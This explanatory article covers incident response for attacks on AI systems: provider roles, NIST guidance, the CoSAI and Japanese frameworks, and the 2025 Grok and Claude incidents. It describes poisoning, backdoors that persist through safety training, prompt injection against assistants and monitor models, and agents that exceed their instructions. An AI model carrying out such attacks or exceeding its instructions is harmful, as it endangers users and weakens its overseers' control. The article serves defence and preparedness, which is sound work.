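# Incident response for attacks on AI systems across cloud, model and application providers

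## AI security incidents, the companies involved and ordinary incident response

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, removing and learning from a security incident. An AI security incident is an event that compromises, or is about to compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of anything that system can reach. That is, someone reads data without permission, alters what the system does, or puts it out of use. Most security teams have written plans for ransomware and hijacked accounts. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a guide by consultants at Deloitte Italy, points out that very few have one for an attack on an AI assistant. Such a plan is also harder to write, because an AI product usually depends on several companies and the evidence is scattered among them.

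Suppose that a maker of gas boilers has a customer-service assistant on its website. One Monday the assistant begins to tell customers whose carbon monoxide alarm keeps sounding to take out the battery. The boiler maker is the deployer: it uses the assistant in its own work and answers for the effects. It bought the assistant from a software firm, the application provider, which wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to a collection of boiler manuals and a tool for booking repairs. The software firm did not train the language model underneath. It pays a model provider for that, and the model runs on machines that belong to a cloud provider, the company that supplies the computers, storage and login systems. (One company can fill two or three of these roles, which makes matters simpler.)

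The boiler maker receives the complaints. The software firm can read the stored conversations and look up which manual passages the assistant was given. Engineers at the model provider can test the current version of the model against earlier ones, and may notice similar advice in other customers' products, but they don't know what a correct boiler manual contains. The cloud provider's staff can find out that somebody logged in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address and replaced a file, but they cannot tell how the file affects answers about alarms.

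Several things could have gone wrong. Someone may have added a false page to the manuals, in which case the software firm has the proof and can delete the page within minutes. An attacker with a stolen password may have swapped the model file, in which case the cloud provider has the login in its logs. The model provider may have trained its newest version on data that an attacker had tampered with, which no other company could establish alone. Or there may have been no attack, and the model provider released an update that gives worse advice.

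### Ordinary incident response

The US government's general guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2004. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025 and takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. Under that definition, an incident is anything that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. Breaches of law, security policy or acceptable use rules also count, as do imminent threats of such breaches.

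The previous revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases, with lessons from the last phase feeding back into preparation. This suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow and a team could deal with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that organisations should often share what they learn at once instead of waiting for the end. They therefore replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Learning became part of "identify" and runs alongside all the other functions.

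| Phase in the 2012 cycle | Functions in the 2025 revision | The work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, identify, protect | Set policy and roles, understand the risks, put safeguards in place |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; improvement (part of identify) | Find possible attacks, analyse them, declare an incident |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, recover; improvement | Stop the spread, remove the cause, restore what the attack damaged |
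| Post-incident activity | Improvement | Review the incident and change plans and safeguards |

The older names are still in everyday use. In a ransomware attack, for example, a program that locks files until the victim pays gets into an office network. Monitoring software raises an alert, and the incident handlers check it against criteria agreed in advance and declare an incident. They then triage it, deciding whether it is real, what kind it is, how bad it is and who must act. They contain it by cutting the infected machines off from the network. They eradicate it by deleting the malware, disabling the stolen accounts and closing the hole the attacker used, and they recover by restoring files from backups, installing patches and changing passwords. These steps require judgment, because the team can learn more about the attack by watching the intruder for another day, but its colleagues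 then go another day without their files.

Revision 3 already provides for other companies to take part. A cloud provider may notice an attack before its customer does, because it can compare events across many customers, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising such providers to contain certain kinds of incident on their behalf. They call this shared responsibility and want the contract to define who does what. The arrangement has one organisation at its centre, with suppliers working for it, but in the boiler case it is hard to identify that organisation. The boiler maker has a contract with the software firm and quite possibly none with the model provider, so it cannot order an older version of the model back into service. The companies have to settle who decides and who must tell whom through a chain of contracts. Industry has begun to write plans specifically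 for AI systems, including the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

### The attacks

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from research. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues it for NIST, and six of the terms are relevant here.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing words from ordinary letters, and a spam filter trained on it began to reject legitimate mail. The attacker may need very little data. In slides from 2025, Vassilev put the share of training data that can induce failures at about 0.001%. Developers of large models collect text from across the web, and some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a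 few of the listed sites and change their content.

Model poisoning is the broader term for corrupting a model through its training data, training process or stored weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). Vassilev and colleagues use it more narrowly, for attackers who tamper with the model or the training process directly. For example, someone might rig a model they made and offer it free on a public download site, and a small company might then build its translation service on it.

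A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have built face-recognition systems that work normally until the person puts on a certain pair of sunglasses. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it because testers do not know the trigger.

In an adversarial input attack, the attacker alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. The alteration is often so slight that a person would not care, but it causes the model to make a mistake. For example, a few changes to the surface of a stop sign can make a car's camera system classify it as a speed-limit sign.

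Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and the material it processes through the same text input, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker can type the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide it in something the model will read later. For example, when an assistant summarises an e-mail, text hidden in it could make the assistant forward the owner's private mail to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues judged in 2025 that no existing defence gave full protection, and advised designers to assume that such attacks will sometimes succeed.

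Poisoning a retrieval store means corrupting the searchable collection of documents from which an application feeds passages to its model, as with the false page in the boiler manuals. In research demonstrations, one document was enough for the attack to work. The model itself is unaffected, so restoring last month's version of it would not help.

### What counts as an AI security incident

The bad update in the boiler case involves no attacker, so a security team may not be the right one to deal with it. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 to prepare guidance on this distinction. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. "AI under attack" covers events in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that comes from using the AI, or from its failing, while its security is intact. Examples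 range from a criminal who gets a model's help with a weapon to a model that invents facts or encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans separate guidance for each category.

NIST and a playbook from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, use the same working definition of an AI security incident. It is any occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises or is about to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on any of these systems. CISA wrote the playbook to encourage companies to share information about such incidents voluntarily, and drew on about 150 specialists who took part in two exercises.

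This definition follows the first half of the general one in Revision 3 almost word for word and drops the second half, about breaches of policy and acceptable use. The omission matters when a user talks a chatbot into giving instructions that its provider has forbidden. No data leaks and no file changes, so on a strict reading of the working definition this is misuse rather than a security incident. McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, argued at the same workshop that it is a security incident whenever a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request, because the user has then defeated a safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues lean toward the same view and list the circumvention of such restrictions among the attacks. McGregor's reading seems more practical for a model provider, whose staff will have to find and close the gap whatever the event is called.

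AI can also be involved in an incident without being its target. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishes between AI as a victim, as a deceiver (for example, writing a more convincing phishing email) and as a force-multiplier that runs an attacker's campaign. He says the working definition covers the victim but not the deceiver, and doesn't say whether it covers the force-multiplier.

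In the boiler case, the planted page and the bad update would produce the same complaints on the same Monday. A 2021 analysis, cited in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), gives some reason to suspect the update first, because 95% of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents it covered involved no attacker. But those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before most companies had chatbots that could be attacked, and the press is more likely to hear about a public blunder than a quiet theft. The figure is therefore little more than a reason to keep an innocent explanation open.

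### Three kinds of evidence

To tell the explanations apart, responders can draw on the model's behaviour, on infrastructure logs and on interaction records.

Behaviour means what the model outputs or does, and a behaviour anomaly is a departure from what someone previously measured or expected. Anyone who can use the assistant can question it, but they need earlier measurements to compare its behaviour against. The model provider normally has the fullest set of measurements, from the tests it ran on each version before release. The application provider has a useful set only if it tested its own product, with its own instructions and manuals.

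Infrastructure logs cover logins, network traffic, deployments, configuration changes and computing use. The cloud provider normally holds the logs for the machines and accounts it runs, while the model and application providers each keep logs of their own releases and settings. Ordinary incident handlers know this kind of evidence best.

Interaction records are the stored prompts, answers, retrieved documents, tool calls and user complaints. The application provider holds most of them, though the deployer often holds the complaints. Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend recording the identity of the user or system behind each exchange. They warn that without interaction records, nobody can establish what happened, when it began or how far it spread. These records are also a privacy risk, because customers type personal and confidential information into chats. The same guide recommends strict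 access rules, fixed deletion dates and masking where possible. However, a company that deletes records after thirty days will have none from the start of an attack that began six weeks ago.

An investigator's access depends on whom they work for. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data, grey-box access is limited to deployment logs and prompts, and black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes that investigators first establish which level they have, then collect the most short-lived evidence first. Inside the model provider, that means saving the contents of running machines before the stored weights. An outsider can usually save little more than questions, answers, timings and the version number that the provider reports. They should ask the provider for disclosure early, because the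 next model update may make the behaviour impossible to reproduce. The boiler maker is an outsider, even though its customers are the ones at risk.

### Where the ordinary assumptions strain

Handlers of ordinary incidents look for indicators of compromise, which Nelson and colleagues define as "technical artifacts or observables" that point to an attack. Typical examples are a malicious file, an odd login or a connection to a server with a bad reputation. An attack on an AI system may leave none of them. Someone can coax a chatbot into revealing another customer's data without malware or a stolen password, and Meghnagi and colleagues note that the exchange appears in network logs as just another successful request. The evidence is in the wording, which an attacker can keep changing, so a list of known malicious phrases stops only careless attackers. The usual indicators are still useful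 when the attacker did break in, as with the swapped model file. Revision 3 also tells organisations to monitor outside services for departures from expected behaviour, and this advice can apply to a model if someone has recorded what behaviour to expect.

An analyst can run a suspicious program repeatedly on an isolated machine and normally see the same behavior each time. Language models, however, usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators must mainly replay the recorded interactions rather than run them again. For the same reason, a support engineer who enters a customer's question and gets a sensible answer has not shown that the customer was mistaken.

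When responders find a flaw in ordinary software, the developer corrects the code and closes that way in. Prompt injection is harder to fix because it exploits the way language models read. Filters and stricter instructions make it more difficult but do not remove the cause. Backdoors can also be hard to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after users had trained the model further for their own purposes, and others in which they persisted through additional safety training. A change that does help may alter the model's answers on unrelated subjects, so Meghnagi and colleagues want every fix followed by a full set of tests, covering both normal use and known attacks. In the meantime, limiting what the assistant can reach, for instance by taking away the booking tool, is often more reliable.

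Finally, recovery relies on a clean backup. Revision 3 tells organisations to check backups for indicators of compromise and corrupted files before restoring anything. That check works for a stolen or altered file but does little for a model that learned from poisoned data, because the file is intact and is the one the provider meant to save. If the poison entered the training data in March, rolling back in September to the June version restores the poison too. Inspecting the model may not settle whether it is poisoned, because according to research that Vassilev and colleagues review, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without making some assumption about the attack. They also describe a technique called poison forensics, which starts from a poisoning detected in service and traces it back to the training examples responsible. Engineers can then work out which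 saved versions predate those examples. The technique needs the training data, which only the model provider has in the boiler case.

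## Published response plans for AI systems and what they change

Several organisations have published advice on adapting ordinary incident response to AI. The most detailed is the framework from CoSAI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, whose governing board approved it in October 2025. It covers language models, retrieval stores and agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks), and includes six sample playbooks, each listing the steps for one kind of incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is more abstract and offers a way to judge how well an organisation could respond. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, mainly contributes one rule about what to prepare before an AI system goes into use.

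### What the Coalition for Secure AI adds to each phase

CoSAI's framework describes its procedure in three versions. The quick-start table follows the six functions of NIST's Revision 3, the executive summary has five phases, and the full workflow keeps the four phases of the 2012 cycle. The versions cover much the same content under different names, so a team that adopts the framework should choose one set of names before an incident.

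For the preparation phase, an ordinary plan calls for a list of machines, accounts and software. To that list CoSAI adds models, datasets, prompts and the outside components they depend on. It also calls for a written rule on who may put new model weights into service, and recommends backing up models and embeddings (the lists of numbers a retrieval store uses to find relevant passages) and practising restoring them. Machine-learning engineers and data scientists join the response team, which should hold a tabletop exercise every quarter. In the boiler case, the list alone would save a lot of time, because a software firm that has recorded which model version, instructions and manuals the assistant used on Friday can find out what had changed by Monday.

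Ordinary plans detect attacks mostly through alerts from networks and machines, and CoSAI's framework adds alerts about conversations. A second language model reads the exchanges and flags suspicious ones, while other software checks for unusual amounts of text and bad user ratings. Staff also read a sample of the riskier conversations. The results should all feed into the security team's ordinary monitoring system, so that an analyst can connect a strange answer to a suspicious login. Because the second model reads what the attacker wrote, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, so the framework calls for strong protection of any monitoring that relies on a language model.

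Once an alert comes in, CoSAI wants responders to confirm that it is a security incident and classify it as a data, model, deployment, infrastructure or user interaction incident. Classifying it is hard at that stage because the groups mostly follow the cause, which may not be known yet. In the boiler case, tampered training data would make it a data incident, a false manual page probably a deployment incident, and a swapped model file an infrastructure incident. The same problem affects one of the framework's own examples, an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". The framework lists this as an agent acting unexpectedly, but instructions hidden in an earlier message and triggered by that word would have the same effect. It seems better to record the group as a guess and base the first decisions on what harm the system can still do.

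The next phase covers containment, eradication and recovery. Before containment, responders should copy the evidence, including the contents of the retrieval store and the model weights. To eradicate the cause, they may delete poisoned data and rebuild the embeddings, return to an earlier model, rewrite the assistant's instructions or filter its answers. They then try to reproduce the attack and restore the service in stages under closer monitoring.

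Two of these steps need more care than CoSAI gives them. It recommends returning to a secure version of the model but doesn't explain how to recognise one, which is the main difficulty when the training data may have been poisoned before the backup was made. Responders also need to retry the attack many times after a fix, because one failed attempt proves little, and ideally they would compare its success rate with the rate from before the fix.

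CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks after the incident and an update of the plan, much as in any other field. What is new is that the model can be trained on the attack to resist it. Normally only the model provider can do this, so the software firm would have to give the provider its records of the attack. CoSAI also warns that ordinary user input may end up in training data, so an attacker's messages could reach the next version of a model unless somebody has kept track of them.

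### What to log

CoSAI lists twelve items that an AI system's logs should contain. Six of them are either specific to AI or the main items used to link events.

| Log field | What an investigator can establish | In the boiler case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether a user typed the attack | Customers asked ordinary questions, so probably nobody did |
| Answer | What the system told people, and whether it gave away private data | How many customers received the advice about the battery |
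| Model name and version | Whether the trouble began with an update | Whether the bad answers started before or after the new version |
| Retrieved documents | Which passages went into an answer | Whether the bad answers all drew on the same manual page |
| Tool calls | What the system did outside the conversation | Whether the assistant also booked or cancelled repairs |
| Session identifier | Which entries in different logs belong to one event | Which of the model provider's records match a customer's complaint |

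The fields are most useful together. If every bad answer drew on one page, and answers that drew on other pages were sound, that page is the likely cause, even if the model provider released an update that weekend.

The other six items are the time, the identity of the user or program, the amount of text processed, the response time, the model's confidence and a measure of gradual change in inputs and outputs. Time and identity are as necessary as in any other log. Confidence is probably the least useful. CoSAI suggests that a very low score may be a sign of an attack, but an assistant can repeat a false manual page with high confidence.

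The model version field in the log, which CoSAI expects to help detect unauthorised swapping of models, will look normal if an attacker replaces a model file but keeps its name. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, would differ after any change. The Japan AI Safety Institute discusses a G7 proposal for each AI system to come with a machine-readable list of its models, datasets and other components, which others could verify using hashes and digital signatures. Logs of retrieved documents have the same weakness. If the log contains only a page's title and the attacker later restores the original text, the investigator will find nothing wrong with the page.

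The list of fields also has no separate entry for the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application provider gives the model. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI calls it essential that investigators can retrieve these instructions, so a team that copies only the list would miss them. A session identifier links records at different companies only if each company passes it on to the next, which they would have to arrange in advance. CoSAI concedes that storing everything is impractical and advises deciding what to keep when designing the system.

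### Containment by type of system

For containment, the framework recommends different first steps for different designs of AI system.

| Type of system | Advice from CoSAI | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Check inputs, filter answers, lower the temperature (the setting for how much chance enters into the choice of words) | A poisoned model is still poisoned |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, delete conversation history | Deletion destroys evidence unless someone has copied it |
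| Model with a retrieval store | Quarantine the source and check retrieved passages | Little help if the model itself is at fault |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten permissions | Tasks may stop halfway |
| Agent with a retrieval store | Combine the measures above and secure the connections between parts | The drawbacks also combine |

Most of this is sensible, and the advice on retrieval stores fits the boiler case well because the assistant can keep running without the suspect manual. Lowering the temperature is more questionable because, although it makes answers more consistent and helps investigators reproduce them, customers will receive a harmful answer more often if it is the model's most likely one.

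Agents are harder to contain. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, raises the problem of stopping an agent in the middle of its work in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a collection of abstracts from the agency's May workshop. For example, an agent moving a repair appointment may have cancelled the old one but not yet booked the new one. If the firm disables the booking tool at that moment, the customer is left without an appointment, so someone has to check unfinished tasks by hand.

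Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity adds in the same NIST collection that responders have to contain agents by restricting what they are authorised to do rather than by isolating parts of a network. An agent may hold valid credentials for a customer database, an e-mail account and a payment service, each at a different company. Disconnecting one computer from the office network leaves those credentials valid, so the team needs a list of them and has to revoke each one.

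In the framework's sample playbook for prompt injection, software scans user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If the attack came from a user, the software suspends the session and a person reviews it. If it came from a retrieved document, the software removes that document or ranks it lower, and if it came from the configuration, the agent goes offline. In each case the software alerts the security team and records the incident.

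If the scan finds nothing, however, the playbook ends. An attacker who uses new wording would get past the scan, so a company should also start the procedure when a customer complains or a tool call can't be explained. CoSAI presents its playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets security software carry out the steps automatically. A smaller fault is that this playbook uses a step type called "decision", which is missing from the framework's own list of the types CACAO allows. A company would probably have to correct the file before its software accepted it.

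### Japan's grid of observability and controllability

The Japan AI Safety Institute first assesses an AI system's observability and controllability. Observability is how well staff can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data, and it corresponds to detection and analysis in an ordinary incident response plan. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour, and it corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery. A system may have both, only one or neither, which gives a two-by-two grid.

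One of the institute's invented scenarios helps explain the grid. A company's call-centre assistant begins telling every caller that returns are free after an attacker hides an instruction in the FAQs it consults. One firm developed the model, a second adapted it for call centres, and a third uses it.

Suppose first that the company can neither observe nor control the system, which the institute calls the unmanaged situation. Returns overwhelm the warehouse, the model's developer reports that the model is working normally, and the firm that adapted it finds nothing unusual in its training logs. The company switches the assistant off without knowing the cause.

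With observability alone, which the institute calls limited control, staff can trace the false answers to one entry but cannot remove it, perhaps because another firm manages the collection. They must either let the false answers continue or shut the assistant down. With controllability alone, which the institute calls limited observation, staff could replace the model, the collection or the instructions separately, but they do not know which is causing the false answers. They may replace a sound model and leave the attacker's entry in place, or replace everything and lose days of service. If the company has both, monitoring detects the edit to the collection and the assistant switches to a backup copy, so callers get correct answers throughout.

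The grid is useful for deciding what to buy or build. A company that already has good logs but can only switch the whole assistant on or off would gain little from more logging. It needs separate switches for tools and documents.

But the grid treats observability as a property of the system, when it depends just as much on who is observing. In the boiler case each company has different evidence, so the same assistant can belong in a different cell for each company. Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, acknowledges that critical factors often lie outside any single organisation. The institute proposes that developers and service providers record the make-up and history of their systems in a common format and share these records. Its document doesn't explain how a customer could oblige them to do so, and Nimura notes that the document doesn't specifically describe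 the readiness of organisations, as opposed to systems.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also makes two factual errors. It attributes the four phases to Revision 3 of NIST's guide, but that revision replaced them with the six functions. This does little harm because the institute's two questions fit either version. The more serious error is that it describes AI as updating itself during operation, and concludes that fixed responses will often fail. The weights of a language model in service normally stay the same until the provider releases a new version. Its memory, retrieved documents and connected tools do change, but companies can keep dated copies of all of these. If they have done so, rollback is more practical than the institute implies.

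For the longer term, the institute proposes another AI system, the "Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest effective containment measure. Its speed would help, particularly against an agent that can do damage in seconds. However, it would have to read logs containing text from the attacker, and CoSAI warns that AI investigation tools can themselves become targets. A cautious company might let the system suspend a single tool by itself but leave larger decisions to people.

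### A containment plan before deployment

Under In-Q-Tel's rule, every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. Brennen, who presented the rule at the workshop, says this is because finding the cause of a failure in a complicated AI system can take weeks. The plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime.

For the boiler assistant, such a plan could be half a page long. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, the software firm replaces its answers about gas, smoke and alarms with a fixed message and an emergency telephone number. The firm leaves the booking tool on unless there are signs of false bookings. A named manager at the boiler maker can order the whole assistant offline at any hour, and the call centre has enough staff on standby to take over. Staff can take all these steps before they know whether the cause is a planted page, a stolen password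 or a bad update.

The rule helps less where stopping the AI is itself dangerous. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes an electricity grid operator that uses an outside vendor's assistant. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action to a tired employee. The operator can't pause the grid while the vendor investigates. A containment plan for such a system has to include a manual procedure that staff practise often enough to be able to use. According to the review, existing frameworks offer infrastructure operators limited guidance on continuous operation and on vendor-controlled models.

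Brennen also lists nine topics that an organisation's response policy should cover. Most are familiar, such as who decides and who communicates, but the guidance on when to watch an attacker and when to intervene needs rethinking for AI. Customers using a public assistant may act on false safety advice while the team watches the attacker, so there is more reason to intervene early than there is on an office network.

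### Whether AI needs separate plans

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Saul argued at the May workshop that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", because teams apply the same planning cycle to new assets and new kinds of failure. James Perry, head of incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike, held that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is complex, short-lived and often unlogged. He presented a draft framework for investigating attacks on it. Lambros disagreed with both. In his abstract for NIST, he keeps the ordinary phases but identifies one specific weakness in each. For instance, investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did unless, before the incident, someone recorded the conditions needed to reproduce it.

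*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from July, comes closest to Perry. Its authors accept that data leaks and privacy breaches fit established practice. In their view, attacks on a model's integrity, model theft, manipulated inputs and misaligned behaviour largely do not, and there is no clear way to detect them, trace them or repair the damage. The priorities came from more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but not among the ten most important areas. The paper discloses that four of its twelve authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The workshop speakers' employers also have commercial interests in this area.

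In practice, Saul disagrees with Lambros and Perry mainly about whether a company should have one response plan or two. Like them, he thinks every phase needs rethinking. He also wants companies to list their AI assets, choose their logs and prepare containment steps in advance, and Lambros and Perry would probably not object to that.

A single response plan seems better than a separate one for AI incidents, because with two plans someone would have to choose between them before anyone knew the cause. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, staff often detect AI incidents through ordinary security monitoring and don't know at first that AI is involved. The opposite also happens, when an investigation into a complaint about an AI system's strange answers uncovers a stolen password. A single plan can begin with the same steps for every incident and add AI-specific instructions on evidence,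 containment and recovery. The institute likewise presents its own scheme as an extension of existing plans.

NIST is moving in the same direction. In May, Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether the resulting incidents were different. They proposed two workstreams, one to update existing practices for attacks on AI and one to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where these threaten national security or public safety. Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance, which is a reasonable test for a document that every kind of response team uses.

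On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the workshop's discussions, in which more than 400 people had taken part. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use to mean AI.) The announcement lists an update of the general guide, SP 800-61, as future work, and mentions possible new resources for model developers and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) had appeared in October, but it concerns agents that exceed their instructions without any attacker. NIST apparently accepts that its general guide needs changes for attacks on AI, but it had not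 yet made them in early November.

### How far anyone has tested the plans

There is little evidence of how these plans perform in a real attack on an AI system. Four of the five case studies in CoSAI's framework concern attacks that researchers devised. The fifth is the data breach at the bank Capital One, which was a real but ordinary break-in to cloud storage. The Japan AI Safety Institute relies on three invented scenarios. In the favourable version of each, its proposed system finds the cause and contains the damage, so the scenarios illustrate the idea without testing it.

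In-Q-Tel has tried its advice in role-playing exercises of about an hour. In the example Brennen describes, which has no attacker, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased, just as officials need it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who may switch the tool off, but not whether a filter would stop a prompt injection. Gekker and colleagues want studies and operational exercises to validate playbooks before companies adopt them widely.

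The lack of results may be partly because few organisations use the plans. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on cyber incidents, recommends the coalition's framework but observes that not many organisations have updated their playbooks for AI. The plans may still be largely right. Advice such as copying evidence before deleting anything has a long record in ordinary incidents, and there is no obvious reason it should fail here. The advice on filters, temperature and automated judges has no such record, so a company should test it on its own system before relying on it.

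The most serious gap concerns the division of work between companies, to which CoSAI devotes one paragraph in a document of more than sixty pages. Under its division, providers, including developers of base models, developers of agents and companies that host models, should make models robust and secure the machines they run on. Consumers, meaning application developers and the organisations that use the products, should control prompts, filter content, monitor compliance and detect incidents. These are mostly duties for normal operation, and the paragraph does not cover who investigates or who may order a rollback. It also leaves detection to consumers, although they have no access to the training data that could reveal a poisoned model. The software firm in the boiler case arguably belongs to both groups. It is a consumer because it built an application, but its assistant can use a booking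 tool, which could make the firm a developer of agents and therefore a provider.

Gekker and colleagues sort response actions by the type of company that would take them. An organisation that uses an AI product may have to disable it, disconnect it from other systems and contact the provider. A model provider may have to withdraw access, stop customers from training the model further or return to an earlier version. Their agenda is a proposal for future playbooks, and they do not resolve what happens when the customer wants a rollback and the provider refuses.

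## Strange answers without an outside attacker in Claude and Grok, 2025

Companies can't sensibly argue about a rollback until they know whether there was an attack. Two incidents in 2025 suggest that this is hard to determine even when a single company has nearly all the evidence. For several hours in May, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball or television. In August and September, Anthropic's AI model Claude gave some users worse answers than usual, and a few of them found Thai characters in the middle of English text.

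In both incidents, users saw a familiar product begin to behave oddly for no visible reason. Anthropic traced Claude's problems to three engineering faults, while xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions. Neither company reported an outside attacker, so the incidents don't show how well investigators would do against someone who hides the evidence. Most of what is known about the causes comes from the companies themselves, and both had a reputation to protect.

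### Three faults in the service behind Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which offer models from several companies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in time.

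The first began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4, which could read a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), and its routing software sent some ordinary requests there by mistake. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and the share of misrouted requests grew from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour two days later. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually did too. One user could therefore get a run of bad answers while a colleague got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

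The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai and Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The third fault affected how Claude chose the next token. Claude computes a probability for each candidate and then picks partly by chance among the most likely. On TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped altogether. Engineers had found a form of this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. On 26 August 2025 (one passage of the post-mortem gives the 25th), they released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a flaw in a shortcut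 for finding the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes and models the shortcut now returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, from 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Sonnet 4: 0.18% at the peak | Below 0.0004% |
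| Corrupted text, 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | None | None |
| Wrong choice of tokens, from 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | None | None |

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 2 September engineers rolled back the setting behind the corrupted text. Two days later they corrected the routing and undid the token change for Haiku 3.5. The routing fix had reached Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but it was still rolling out on Bedrock when the post-mortem came out.

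### Why the faults were hard to find

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. The tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task may not detect it. The results were also noisy, and Anthropic admits it relied on them too heavily. It has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the live service. Continuous testing seems more important for a routing fault, because a test on a correctly chosen server would pass every time.

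Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. The rules are reasonable, but here they kept engineers from much of the most useful evidence, because an occasional fault is difficult to reproduce without the exact exchange that went wrong. Anthropic's remedy is to ask users to report bad answers through a command in Claude Code or a button in its apps, and to build tools for investigating this feedback without weakening privacy. This works for faults that annoy people, but would work less well for an attack whose victims don't notice anything wrong.

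Complaints jumped on 29 August, and the deployment records already contained the explanation, a load-balancing change made that day. Nobody connected the two straight away because Anthropic had no clear way of matching complaints to its recent changes, and this one looked harmless. The company doesn't describe step by step how it finally matched them, but it credits users who supplied specific examples and patterns across different kinds of use. In the clearest case, engineers who had already found the token fault in Haiku 3.5 noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted it, and on 12 September they rolled back the change for Opus 3 too. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

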